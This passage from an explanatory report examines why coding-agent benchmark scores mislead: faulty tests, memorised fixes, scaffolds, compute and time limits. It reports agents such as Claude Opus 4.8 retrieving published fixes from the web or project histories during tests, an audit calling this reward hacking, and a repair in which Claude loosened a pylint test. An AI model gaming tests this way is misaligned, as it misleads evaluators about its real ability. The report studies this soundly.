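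On the same kind of leaderboard, stronger tests lower an entry's score by an average of 73 tasks, and looser tests raise it by up to about 45. The two errors partly cancel in an agent's score, so the total looks more trustworthy than the individual results behind it.

### Automatic audits and repaired tasks

Having six engineers check each task for faults is expensive, and language models can now do much of the checking. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) describe an agent they built that reads a task's instructions, software environment and tests, and cites the files behind each fault it reports. They ran it on 168 benchmarks and found major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks, but in only 14.1% of the coding tasks. The agent flagged both pylint-4551 and sympy-18199 without access to OpenAI's post. It also found 14 of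 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 had independently corrected.

The agent can also read records of earlier attempts to find faults that appear only when the code runs. Reviewers manually checked 25 major faults that it reported in Verified this way and fully confirmed 92% of them. Removing flagged tasks raised average performance on Verified by 9.9%. That increase alone is weak evidence that the tests were unfair, because removing any group of unusually hard tasks raises the average.

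*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that the makers of a scientific programming benchmark confirmed 12 faults that a similar tool had found in it.

Aggarwal and Hu tested their two judges on 206 tasks with known answers. The judges caught 89% of the tasks that people had identified as too strict and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. These were clear cases, so the judges' accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown. Aggarwal and Hu also cite a comparison of automatic auditors in which counting any flag on a faulty task as a success, even when the auditor gave the wrong reason, overstated the auditor's success by up to 54 points.

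The audits of Verified and Pro give quite different totals:

| Audit | Benchmark | Tasks reviewed | Judged faulty | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | Verified | 40 | 14 | 5–10% (estimate) |
| Wang, Xu and He | Verified | 500 | 68 | 13.6% |
| OpenAI, February | Verified | 138 | 82 | 16.4% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Verified | 500 | 117 | 23.4% |
| OpenAI, July (agents) | Pro | 286 | 200 | 27.4% |
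| OpenAI, July (engineers) | Pro | 286 | 249 | 34.1% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Pro | 731 | 258 | 35.3% |

Even similar totals can refer to different problems. Wang, Xu and He listed only one task whose tests require exact wording that the issue doesn't give, while OpenAI counted 49 whose tests require some unstated detail. Wang, Xu and He were mainly comparing issues with pull requests, and 30 of their 68 tasks had a reference solution that was incomplete or introduced a new bug. A ceiling calculated from one of these audits therefore depends heavily on that audit's definition of a fault.

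Some researchers have begun to repair tasks instead of discarding them. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2026, started from 119 public Pro tasks with publicly reported problems and revised 102 of them, 75 because their tests were too narrow. Many faults probably remain, since Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 201 tasks besides those 75, and the repaired version left at least 174 of the 201 unchanged.

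Repairing a test that is too strict can make it too lenient. In one of Aggarwal and Hu's repairs, Claude loosened a pylint test so that it accepted any absolute file path containing the name "pylint". Correct solutions now pass, but so would a patch that returned the wrong folder, such as `/tmp/pylint`.

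## Answers known from training or found during the test

A system can pass a task with an unfair test if it can reproduce the human fix from its training data or look it up during the test. Both count as *contamination*, because the system gets the answer without solving the problem. A system with access to a few more answers than its rivals can score a point or two higher.

### How fixes get into the training data

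AI companies train their models on large collections of public code, and the benchmarks take their tasks from the same public projects. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) looked at six bug-fixing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and found that more than 85% of the projects they draw on appear in The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training models.

A company can train its models on the answers without collecting the benchmark itself. It usually copies a recent version of each project so that its models learn current code, and that version contains every earlier fix that nobody has removed. More than half of the fixes in the six benchmarks were still in place. Most of the fixes date from before 2023, while the training data of nearly all leading models runs into 2024 or later.

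Release notes and online discussions can reveal further details, and a vague memory of them may be enough. The tests for the task django-14725 require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly require. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recalled during the task that Django had perhaps added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2". The model still had to write the code, but it already had the one detail that a programmer was unlikely to work out from the issue.

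OpenAI uses this task as its example of the 31 nearly impossible ones that GPT-5.2 solved. Together, the 31 are worth 6.2 points on Verified. If the model recalled the missing detail from training in only five of them, that added one point to its score.

### What models can recall

OpenAI then tested how much GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could recall about the Verified tasks. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the reference solution and the tests, then questioned each model over 15 turns and could change its approach after every answer. Another model judged how much new information about the task each answer contained and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, a further judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer in its questions.

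All three models could recall some tasks in detail:

- GPT-5.2 received a fragment of an issue about Django's login system. It named the right file and function and reproduced the condition that the fix had added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change to the astronomy library Astropy, including the programmer's comment above it, word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier of the Django username task, the one whose fix replaces `$` with `\Z`. It gave the substance of the issue and reproduced the changes to both lines.

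OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could recall, so the probe can't be used to estimate how many points recall added to a model's score. Its examples also include very easy tasks, such as fixing the username pattern. Any leading model could probably do that without remembering the answer, in which case remembering it would add nothing to the score.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does report how often models recall benchmark tasks. Human experts revealed each issue in stages, from broad to specific, to a model that couldn't see the code, and checked whether its answers contained details it had not yet been given. Every model tested showed evidence of recall on more than 65% of the Verified tasks, and recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure includes cases where a model only named an affected file or function,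 which it might sometimes guess.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) compared Verified with similar tasks to separate guessing from memory. They gave ten models the text of an issue and the name of the project, and asked which file needed to change. The best model, OpenAI's o3, named a correct file for 76% of the Verified tasks. On issues from popular projects outside SWE-bench, accuracy reached only 53%.

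Some issues mention the faulty file, so the researchers repeated the comparison without issues that contained file paths or import statements. They also removed functions from the faulty files and asked models to rewrite the functions from the issue and the remaining code. The overlap in the table below is the share of five-token sequences in the model's code that also appear in the human fix.

| Source of the tasks | Correct file named (o3) | Overlap with the human fix (Claude Opus 4) |
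|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70% | 34.9% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 63% | 28.7% |
| Mostly newer issues, same projects | 50% | 18.2% |
| Other popular projects | 47% | 13.9% |

The decline within the same projects is the strongest evidence, because a model that merely knew Django well should do about as well on newer Django issues as on older ones. However, OpenAI's reviewers removed vaguely described tasks when they selected Verified, so its issues may contain better clues. The comparison with other projects is even weaker evidence, because their files may be harder to guess.

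Finding the right file is a large part of solving a task on this benchmark. More than 80% of Verified tasks require changes to only one file, according to *RepoMirage* (2026), and GPT-5 opened a single file in 53.8% of the tasks it solved. A model that has memorized where a fix belongs can skip most of the search, even if it can't reproduce the fix.

To test for exact recall, Liang and colleagues also gave eight models only the lines of code preceding each change and asked them to continue. The models reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of Verified tasks, and Claude Opus 4 had the highest rate. Some of these passages are short enough to guess, so the rates probably overestimate memorization.

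### How known answers raise a score

A simple model shows how much these memories could matter. Suppose that a system can solve a share *p* of the tasks by its own work, and that it knows the answer to a share *m* of the rest. Its score is then

score = *p* + *m*(1 − *p*)

If a system can solve 75% of tasks by its own work (*p*) and knows the answers to 10% of the rest (*m*), it scores 77.5%. If *m* rises to 14%, the score rises to 78.5% with no change in ability. On Verified, the system would fail 125 tasks by its own work, so it gains that point by knowing five more of those answers.

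Contamination can also reverse a ranking. If system A has the answers to 10% of the problems and solves 76% of the rest, it scores 78.4%. If system B has the answers to 16% and solves 75% of the rest, it scores 79.0%. B then leads by 0.6 points, although A is the better programmer.

When two systems know the same share of the remaining answers, their ranking stays correct but the gap between them shrinks:

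difference in scores = (1 − *m*)(*p*₁ − *p*₂)

If two models have the answers to half of the tasks they can't otherwise solve, a true difference of 4 points between them appears as 2. A small gap in scores may therefore reflect a larger difference in ability.

The recall rates from the experiments include tasks that the model could have solved anyway, so they don't estimate *m*, which covers only the tasks it would otherwise fail. Remembering a fix also doesn't guarantee success. Wu and colleagues found 30 Verified tasks that all of the top ten entries failed, although the fixes had probably been in their training data. In 16 of these, the agents looked for the bug in the wrong place.

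### Estimates of the effect on scores

One way to estimate the effect is to compare scores on tasks whose answers a model has probably seen with scores on tasks whose answers it probably hasn't. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so Wu and colleagues inferred it in two steps:

1. They checked whether a model had learned from a project. They collected pieces of code that recur within the project but are rare elsewhere, gave the model the beginning of each piece, and counted how often it produced the next word exactly. They then calculated how likely that many hits would be for a model that had never seen the project.
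2. They checked whether the fix was still in the project's code on the date when the model's training data ended. If the code had changed too much for a direct comparison, they ran the task's tests to see whether the newer code did the same job.

The analysis found traces of the projects behind SWE-bench Verified in every closed model it covered. For the Claude 4 models, it classified 326 of the 500 fixes as seen and 174 as clean. The top ten entries as of October 2025 all scored lower on the clean tasks than on the full benchmark, with relative drops of 5.2% to 11.8%. The leading entry fell from 78.8% to 74.7%, and the tenth from 70.4% to 62.1%.

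Part of this fall occurs because the clean tasks are harder, not because of memory. Engineers had expected 14% of them to take between one and four hours, compared with 8% of the whole benchmark. Applying each entry's success rates on the clean tasks to the full benchmark's mix of difficulties reduces the leader's fall from 4.1 to 1.2 points and the tenth entry's from 8.3 to 5.3. With only 174 tasks, a score of 74.7% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 6.5 points. The adjusted falls are still as large as the gaps that readers use to rank these entries, but the data are too sparse to correct the ranking.

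The effect was much larger for older models. On clean tasks, a 2023 model lost 42.5% of its original score, while a 2025 model lost 5.2%. Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models depend less on memory and that large improvements on the leaderboard are genuine. The simple model above predicts some of the difference between older and newer models, because a system with a higher *p* has fewer failures that known answers could turn into passes.

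Chen and colleagues estimated the effect by disguising the tasks. They reworded the issues, systematically renamed files and functions, changed the order of the code and rewrote passages near the bug, while keeping the program's behaviour the same. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. They then ran three models on the original and disguised versions of Verified:

| Model | Original | Disguised | Change (points) |
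|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |

A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, fell by 14.4 points on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall. The disguise also moved GPT-5.4-mini from 2.2 points ahead of GPT-5.1 to 0.6 points behind it.

Renaming alone caused most of the fall. Rewording the issues had almost no effect, which suggests that the models did not depend on the benchmark's exact text. On one Django task, the agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

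However, new names could make the work harder even for a model with no memory of the project, since a reader can infer less about a database query from "LedgerSuite" than from "QuerySet". To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports their explanation only weakly, because a fall as steep as the one on Verified would have meant only four or five fewer solved tasks, a difference that chance could easily hide.

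Laboratories also screen their own results. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a check in which a Claude model estimates the probability that each patch came from memory. If the estimate for any compared model's patch exceeds a chosen threshold, Anthropic removes that task from every model's score. At the reference threshold, the check removed 8–15% of the tasks, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by up to 3.5 points. Mythos Preview stayed well ahead, but a correction of that size would erase most leads between rival models.

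Similarity checks work best for detecting copied code. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes restructuring code and writing tests, compared agents' successful solutions with the human ones and found far less similarity than copying would produce. But a model can reproduce one crucial name from training and still write the rest of the code differently from the human solution, so low similarity can't rule out the kind of help that GPT-5.2 had with `edit_only`.

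### Evidence that does not settle the question

Liu and colleagues found no clear link between a task's age and its solve rate on Verified. Older tasks have been public for longer, so models that benefit from memory might do better on them. The correlation between a fix's year and the share of the top ten entries that solved the task was −0.069, with a 95% interval from −0.148 to +0.012. Older tasks had slightly higher solve rates, which is consistent with memory, but the interval includes zero.

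This is weak evidence against contamination, though, because nearly all of the fixes were public before the leading models' training data ended. A single copy of a project in the training data could contain both a fix from 2015 and one from 2022. The test could detect a difference in exposure between old and new tasks, but it would miss contamination that affected all of them equally.

Scores also drop sharply from Verified to SWE-bench Pro, by 15 to 19 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's probe found that no model could reproduce a complete fix from Pro. The drop is still not a measure of contamination, because no one has separated the possible effect of memory from the effects of Pro's larger changes, wider range of programming languages, and different test faults.

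*SaltBench* (Hickey, 2026) argues that tasks drawn from public sources always carry a chance that the model has seen the answer, and that nobody can quantify this chance. The existing studies support a weaker conclusion. They can't give a reliable correction for any one model, but their estimates of contamination's effect on scores range from about one point to more than ten, so it could easily account for a lead of a point or two.

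### Looking up the fix during the test

Because the fixes are public, an agent that never saw a fix in training may still be able to find it during the test if the environment allows internet access or includes the project's later history.

Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, measured how often this happens. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an auditing agent that read the complete records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on Pro, one for each public task, without knowing which had passed. The agent judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a published fix instead of working one out. Most of these fixes came from the public web and the others from project histories.

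Cursor then reran the tests with both sources closed. Agents could still download the software packages they needed, but they had no other internet access. On Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 changed by less than a point.

Opus 4.8 could solve roughly three-quarters of the tasks on which it had looked up the answer, so retrieving a fix often saved it work without changing the result. It passed about 637 tasks with access open, and by the auditor's figure of 63%, it had looked up the answer on about 400 of them. With access closed, it passed only about 100 fewer tasks.

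Composer lost more points than Opus when access was closed because it had more failures that open access could turn into passes. In the formula for known answers, *p* is the score with access closed, and *m* is the share of the remaining tasks that open access turned into passes. That share was about 52% for Opus (14.1 of 27.0 points) and 45% for Composer (20.7 of 46.0).

### How open access changes the gaps between models

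Cursor repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of similar tasks in other programming languages. The labels in brackets are reasoning-effort settings, where "xhigh" means extra high:

| Model | Access open | Access closed | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | −9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% | −4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | −7.5 |
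| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | −3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | −3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | −0.3 |

Opus 4.8 led its predecessor by 6.4 points with access open but by 1.6 points with access closed, so three-quarters of the apparent improvement disappeared. Composer 2.5 led GPT-5.4 by less than 0.2 points with access open and trailed it by 3.6 with access closed.

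Open access also exaggerated the benefit of higher reasoning effort. Moving Opus 4.8 from the "high" setting to "max" raised its score by 8.1 points with open access and 2.8 points with closed access. Some of the extra effort seems to have gone into finding published answers. GPT models showed smaller differences between open and closed access in Cursor's tests, so this behaviour doesn't simply increase with ability.

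These figures depend on Cursor's set-up. Jain notes that the agents looked for fixes more often when their instructions told them to keep working. Closing the internet may also have blocked some legitimate research, such as reading documentation. If so, the drops in score overstate the effect of retrieved answers. Jain reports no error rate for the auditor. Planting known cases could help measure it, as *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) did by giving an agent the human fix and telling it not to reveal this.

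Cursor has a commercial interest in the result because it competes with the companies whose models it tested and promotes its own benchmark, CursorBench, which uses private code. But it also published the embarrassing result that its own model's score fell the most on Pro.

Other testers have found the same weakness. CAIS, which has no competing benchmark to sell, found agents retrieving existing fixes on Pro and closed both routes before running its own evaluation. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve reported in a May 2026 audit that Claude models had read answers in the project histories supplied with Pro. Datacurve stands to gain if testers abandon Pro, because it makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE.

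The CAIS scores also fit Cursor's finding that older Claude models gained little from open access. With access closed, Claude Opus 4.5 came within 0.2 points of the score Anthropic reported, and Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, compared with a reported 53.4%. The scaffolds differed, so these comparisons are approximate.

This evidence doesn't prove that laboratories' published scores contain retrieved answers. Anthropic reported 69.2% for Opus 4.8 on Pro, which is below both the 73.0% that Cursor measured with access closed and the 87.1% it measured with access open. To judge whether a launch score has the same problem as Cursor's open test, a reader has to know how the laboratory set up the environment.

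### What testers have changed

The maintainers of SWE-bench have since removed the later project history from their test environments, and did further work on the problem in early 2026. Cursor had used copies from before the correction. Epoch AI's set-up for Verified also blocks both routes. These measures stop an agent from looking up the fix, but the model may still remember it from training.

The Decoder reported that the ranking changed when Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. DeepSWE also has different tasks, so retrieved answers may not explain the whole shift.

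Artificial Analysis now checks successful attempts on two of its three benchmarks for retrieved answers. Under its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, an attempt in which the agent retrieved the answer scores zero, even if the agent also did real work on the task. On Terminal-Bench, an agent still passes if it searches for the answer, finds nothing and then solves the task.

Scoring retrieved answers as zero can produce a much lower score than closing access. If Cursor had applied that rule to Opus 4.8's open run on Pro, the score would have dropped from 87.1% to about 32%, while closing access gave 73.0%. The rule gives no credit for tasks that the model could have solved but looked up instead, so the lower score partly measures how often it looks up answers. Two testers who both correct for contamination could therefore publish scores for the same model that differ by about 40 points.

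## How agent software and computing resources change the score

Besides network access, a coding score depends on the model, the scaffold, the reasoning-effort setting and the machine's time and memory limits. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports results for a "system", meaning the model, scaffold and reasoning-effort setting together. Changing any of those three, or the machine's limits, can move the score by more than a typical lead in a launch table.

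### What scaffolds do differently

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) covers the source code of 13 open-source scaffolds, which show little agreement on design. One gives the model no tools to call, while another offers 37 kinds of action. Across the group, there are seven methods for shortening a conversation that is getting too long for the model's *context window*, the amount of text it can take in at once.

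Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, changed only how a scaffold manages the conversation. One version kept everything in order. The other shortened old command results as the window filled up, and stepped in when the model repeated itself or stalled. On 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the second version raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72, or 17 points. The window was very small, at 20,480 tokens. With a large window the change made almost no difference, as Arjmandi (2026) notes in *Harness or Model?*

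### Scaffolds on the public leaderboard

In their audit of SWE-bench submissions, Liu and colleagues compared entries to Verified that used the same model in different scaffolds:

| Model | Scaffolds | Gap between best and worst (tasks) | In points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9 | 149 | 29.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 8 | 99 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 78 | 15.6 |

Among models that appeared in at least two scaffolds, the median gap between scaffolds for the same model was 15.6 points, while the whole top thirty spans only 8.8 points. When Liu and colleagues held the scaffold fixed and compared models, the median gap was 12.0 points, so the scaffold and the model seem to matter about equally on this leaderboard.

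Part of each gap has other causes. Some teams submitted the same model and scaffold more than once, and their results differed by a median of 5.4 points. The software company EPAM submitted its agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times and solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. A scaffold can change a lot between submissions even if its name stays the same.

If a good scaffold added the same number of points to every model, readers could subtract that number and recover a ranking of the models. But the better scaffold can depend on the model. EPAM's agent did better than a scaffold called Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and worse with GPT-4o. The difference between the two scaffolds shifted by 15.1 points from one model to the other. Statisticians call this an *interaction*. An invented example with an interaction of about that size shows the problem:

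| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
|---|---|---|
| **Model X** | 70% | 60% |
| **Model Y** | 62% | 67% |

Model X leads model Y by 8 points in scaffold A but trails it by 7 in scaffold B. Adding the same number of points to both models' scores in scaffold B would still leave Y ahead there, and neither ranking is the "true" one. Liu and colleagues tested nine interactions on Verified, and six remained statistically significant after the Holm correction.

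### Controlled comparisons

When researchers run one model in several scaffolds themselves, with the same tasks and similar limits, they mostly find smaller effects. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 0 to 8 points. The 8-point gap was a difference of only four tasks, and its 95% interval ran from 0 to 18 points.

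Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured how much results change when the same model is rerun in the same scaffold, a comparison that earlier studies lacked. They used seven models and three scaffolds: Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest Verified tasks, switching scaffolds changed the result of 13% of tasks in the median comparison. Rerunning the same setup also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%.

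The study also ran four of the models on the easier Verified tasks. In eight of the twelve comparisons between scaffolds, it could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. These differences were not significant after correction for multiple tests, but they are as large as many leads between rival models.

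There were clear exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points. One likely reason is a limit on the length of a single response. Claude Code prompts the model to continue after a cut-off, while OpenCode does not. Thirty-four OpenCode attempts ended at a cut-off, and all but one failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. The effect of the scaffold therefore also depended on the model in the controlled data.

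Several things could explain why the leaderboard shows larger effects:

- Teams choose a model and a scaffold together and tune one to the other. A strong team's extra work then looks like an effect of its scaffold.
- The gap between the best and worst of nine scaffolds tends to be larger than the gap among three.
- The leaderboard includes early experimental scaffolds, while Liu and Han tested widely used products.
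- Some scaffolds connect badly to a benchmark. In one study that Liu and Han cite, the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

Newer models may also depend less on their scaffold, but the evidence is mixed. *FrogNano* (2026), written by the developers of a small coding model, reports that the scaffold mattered for that model, while the larger MiniMax-M2.5 scored 66.5% in both scaffolds they tried. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a controlled study on a test for general assistants, found that the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from elaborate scaffolds on the harder questions.

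Even in controlled comparisons, the choice of scaffold can have a large effect. In repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 scored 63.5% in one scaffold and 34.9% in another. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks from a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. Across scaffolds, scores varied by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the scaffold often matters more than the model when the models are about equally capable. In the data from Dan and colleagues, the model mattered more, explaining 2.7% of the variation in results while the scaffold explained 0.3%. However, their three models differed more than models next to each other on a leaderboard usually do. A scaffold effect of 2 points is enough to reverse the order of two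 models that are a point apart.

A scaffold's average effect can hide larger effects on particular kinds of task. Arjmandi compared each vendor's own scaffold with a neutral one on 80 private tasks. The vendor's scaffold was 1.25 points worse for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.25 points better for GPT-5.5, and neither difference was significant. But Opus did 9.0 points worse in Anthropic's scaffold on repository tasks and 23.7 points better on contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so the pattern needs to be tested again on new data. If it holds, the mix of tasks in a benchmark could determine which scaffold looks better.

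### Anthropic's experiment with computing resources

In February 2026, Anthropic showed in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* that the machine alone can also change a score. Anthropic began the experiment when its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the computing system, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

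Each task runs in a *container*, an isolated software environment with its own share of memory and processing power. A tester sets both the amount of these resources the container is guaranteed and the limit at which the system shuts it down. Terminal-Bench recommends one amount for each task, and Anthropic had used it for both values, so even a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The official leaderboard ran on a service that tolerated such spikes.

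Anthropic then tested one Claude model under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. The scaffold and the tasks stayed the same.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | no significant change (p = 0.40) |
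| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

Giving the agent up to three times the recommended resources prevented crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed were not on the way to a correct solution. Raising resources beyond three times the recommended amount increased the score by almost 4 points, while errors fell by only 1.6 points. The additional resources let the agent use approaches that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

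One task, bn-fit-modify, requires fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some AI models start by installing a standard collection of data-science tools, which uses up the available memory when the limit is tight, before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory. Even when all models get the same limit, the choice of limit therefore favours one approach.

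The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 tasks ten times each and found that providing five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Other Claude models showed an effect in the same direction, but Anthropic did not rigorously test other companies' models.

Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads of less than 3 points until testers have documented and matched their settings. Moderate changes in computing resources moved its Terminal-Bench score by just under 2 points, and sampling error adds to that. The 3-point threshold is a rough guide and is probably too low for Terminal-Bench, where chance alone gives a single run a standard error of more than 4 points.

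### Time limits

A slow agent can fail a task that it would have solved with more time. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark, ran out of time. A longer time limit closed a 20-point gap between two scaffolds with GPT-5.4 and reduced a 30-point gap to 5 points with GPT-5.4 mini. Much of the apparent difference in problem-solving was therefore due to speed.

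Laboratories do not all run benchmarks with the same time and memory limits. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing these limits from Terminal-Bench 2 raised scores by roughly 5–10%. Most of the companies it covered published scores with the limits in place, but the developers of the Qwen models published scores without them. A table that combines both kinds of score gives the Qwen models an advantage.

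Testers also differ in how they score attempts that run out of time. Arjmandi stopped agents after 20 minutes and graded whatever they had written, and 22 of the 81 interrupted attempts passed. Eleven of those passes came from Claude Opus 4.8 in the neutral scaffold. If Arjmandi had counted interrupted attempts as failures, that combination's score would have fallen from 50.0% to about 43%. It would then have trailed Anthropic's own scaffold by 5 to 6 points instead of leading it by 1.25.

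### Effort settings

More reasoning usually raises scores, but not for every model or with every increase in effort. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis for businesses, compared effort settings on the same tasks. Moving from "high" to "extra-high" added 1.9 to 11.5 points for the GPT-6 and Claude models. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 26.9 at medium and 26.2 at high, and Qwen 3.8 Max fell from 26.3 to 24.4. A table that reports every model at its highest setting could therefore slightly understate the best scores of some models.

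Higher effort also takes longer, so its benefit depends on the time limit. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) found high pass rates on tasks that models finished in time, even where timeouts lowered their overall scores. Those tasks may have been easier, so these rates don't show how the models would have done with unlimited time.

*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) warns that "high" effort does not necessarily give a model the same amount of reasoning in two different scaffolds. The setting can also fail to take effect, as when Epoch AI tested an open model through several hosting companies and one did not receive the setting correctly. Through that company, the model performed the same at all three effort levels.

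### Omitted tasks and crashed attempts

Technical problems can also change which tasks count. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 Verified tasks because of problems with the software environments. Such omissions usually shift a score only slightly, but readers can check this only if the tester lists the missing tasks.

Research papers can omit many more tasks. *Self-Harness* (2026) used 64 of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, leaving out those that depended on unreliable outside resources or needed images. Scores on the remaining tasks can be compared between versions of one scaffold, but not with scores on the public leaderboard.

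How crashes are counted also affects the score. Gupta and colleagues count every crash as a failure, while Liu and Han remove crashed attempts from the total. If 5.8% of attempts crash and an agent solves 60% of all tasks, removing the crashes raises its score to 63.7%. Anthropic's results suggest that this score would be too high, since most of its crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Counting every crash as a failure makes the score slightly too low, and preventing crashes avoids both errors.

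### What makes two scores comparable

Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for finding out how much a model can do. A standard scaffold can still favor some models. Gupta and colleagues found that GPT models edit files best with a particular patch command, and that Grok 4.20 did better with separate tools for viewing and editing. Their own scaffold, which makes small adjustments for each model family, matched or beat the published score in 61 of 66 cases, so a largely shared scaffold need not hold models back.

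Two scores are comparable if the testers matched the following settings, or published enough detail for a reader to judge the differences:

| Part of the test | What to match or publish |
|---|---|
| Model | exact version, effort setting, and the company and interface that served it |
| Scaffold | version, instructions, tools, and method of shortening long conversations |
| Limits | time, number of steps and length of responses, and how the tester grades interrupted attempts |
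| Machine | guaranteed memory and processing power, and the limits at which the system stops an attempt |
| Network | which sites and services the agent can reach |
| Tasks | benchmark version, omitted tasks, and treatment of crashes |
| Runs | number of attempts per task, and rules for repeating one |

Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed amount of computing resources and the shutdown limit separately, and choosing them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than would be expected by chance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a shutdown limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition.

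Testers can rarely give every scaffold identical conditions. Liu and Han gave their three scaffolds the same maximum number of steps and the same network restrictions, but some time limits still differed. They listed each remaining difference and checked its effect. For example, with Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode had less time than Claude Code on the hardest tasks, and some of its attempts timed out. When they reran it with the longer limit, the timeouts disappeared, but it solved only one more task over two runs.

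## Replacing and maintaining benchmarks

Matching the scaffold, the machine and the limits makes two scores comparable, but it doesn't help if both systems solve the same tasks or have memorized the answers. Benchmark makers then have to change the tasks. They repair faulty tasks, commission harder ones, switch to private code, or keep collecting new ones. Making a task carefully can take an expert a week, so the most carefully made benchmarks tend to be small, and chance has a large effect on their scores.

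### Continuous maintenance at Terminal-Bench

Some faults appear only after people have used a benchmark for a while. Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 when it released version 2.1 on 6 May. Nine tasks relied on something on the internet that had since changed. Eight gave agents too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests. For example, one task's instructions specified a database query in PostgreSQL's language, but its tests required the language of a different system, Spark.

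The repairs raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code by 12.1 points, which is more than the 7.4 points that separated the top ten on version 2.0. The ranking changed much less. Buchanan and colleagues, who audited the tasks for version 2.1, compared 19 agents on both versions and found a rank correlation of 0.958. The formula uses each agent's change in rank, *d*, and the number of agents, *n*:

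correlation = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

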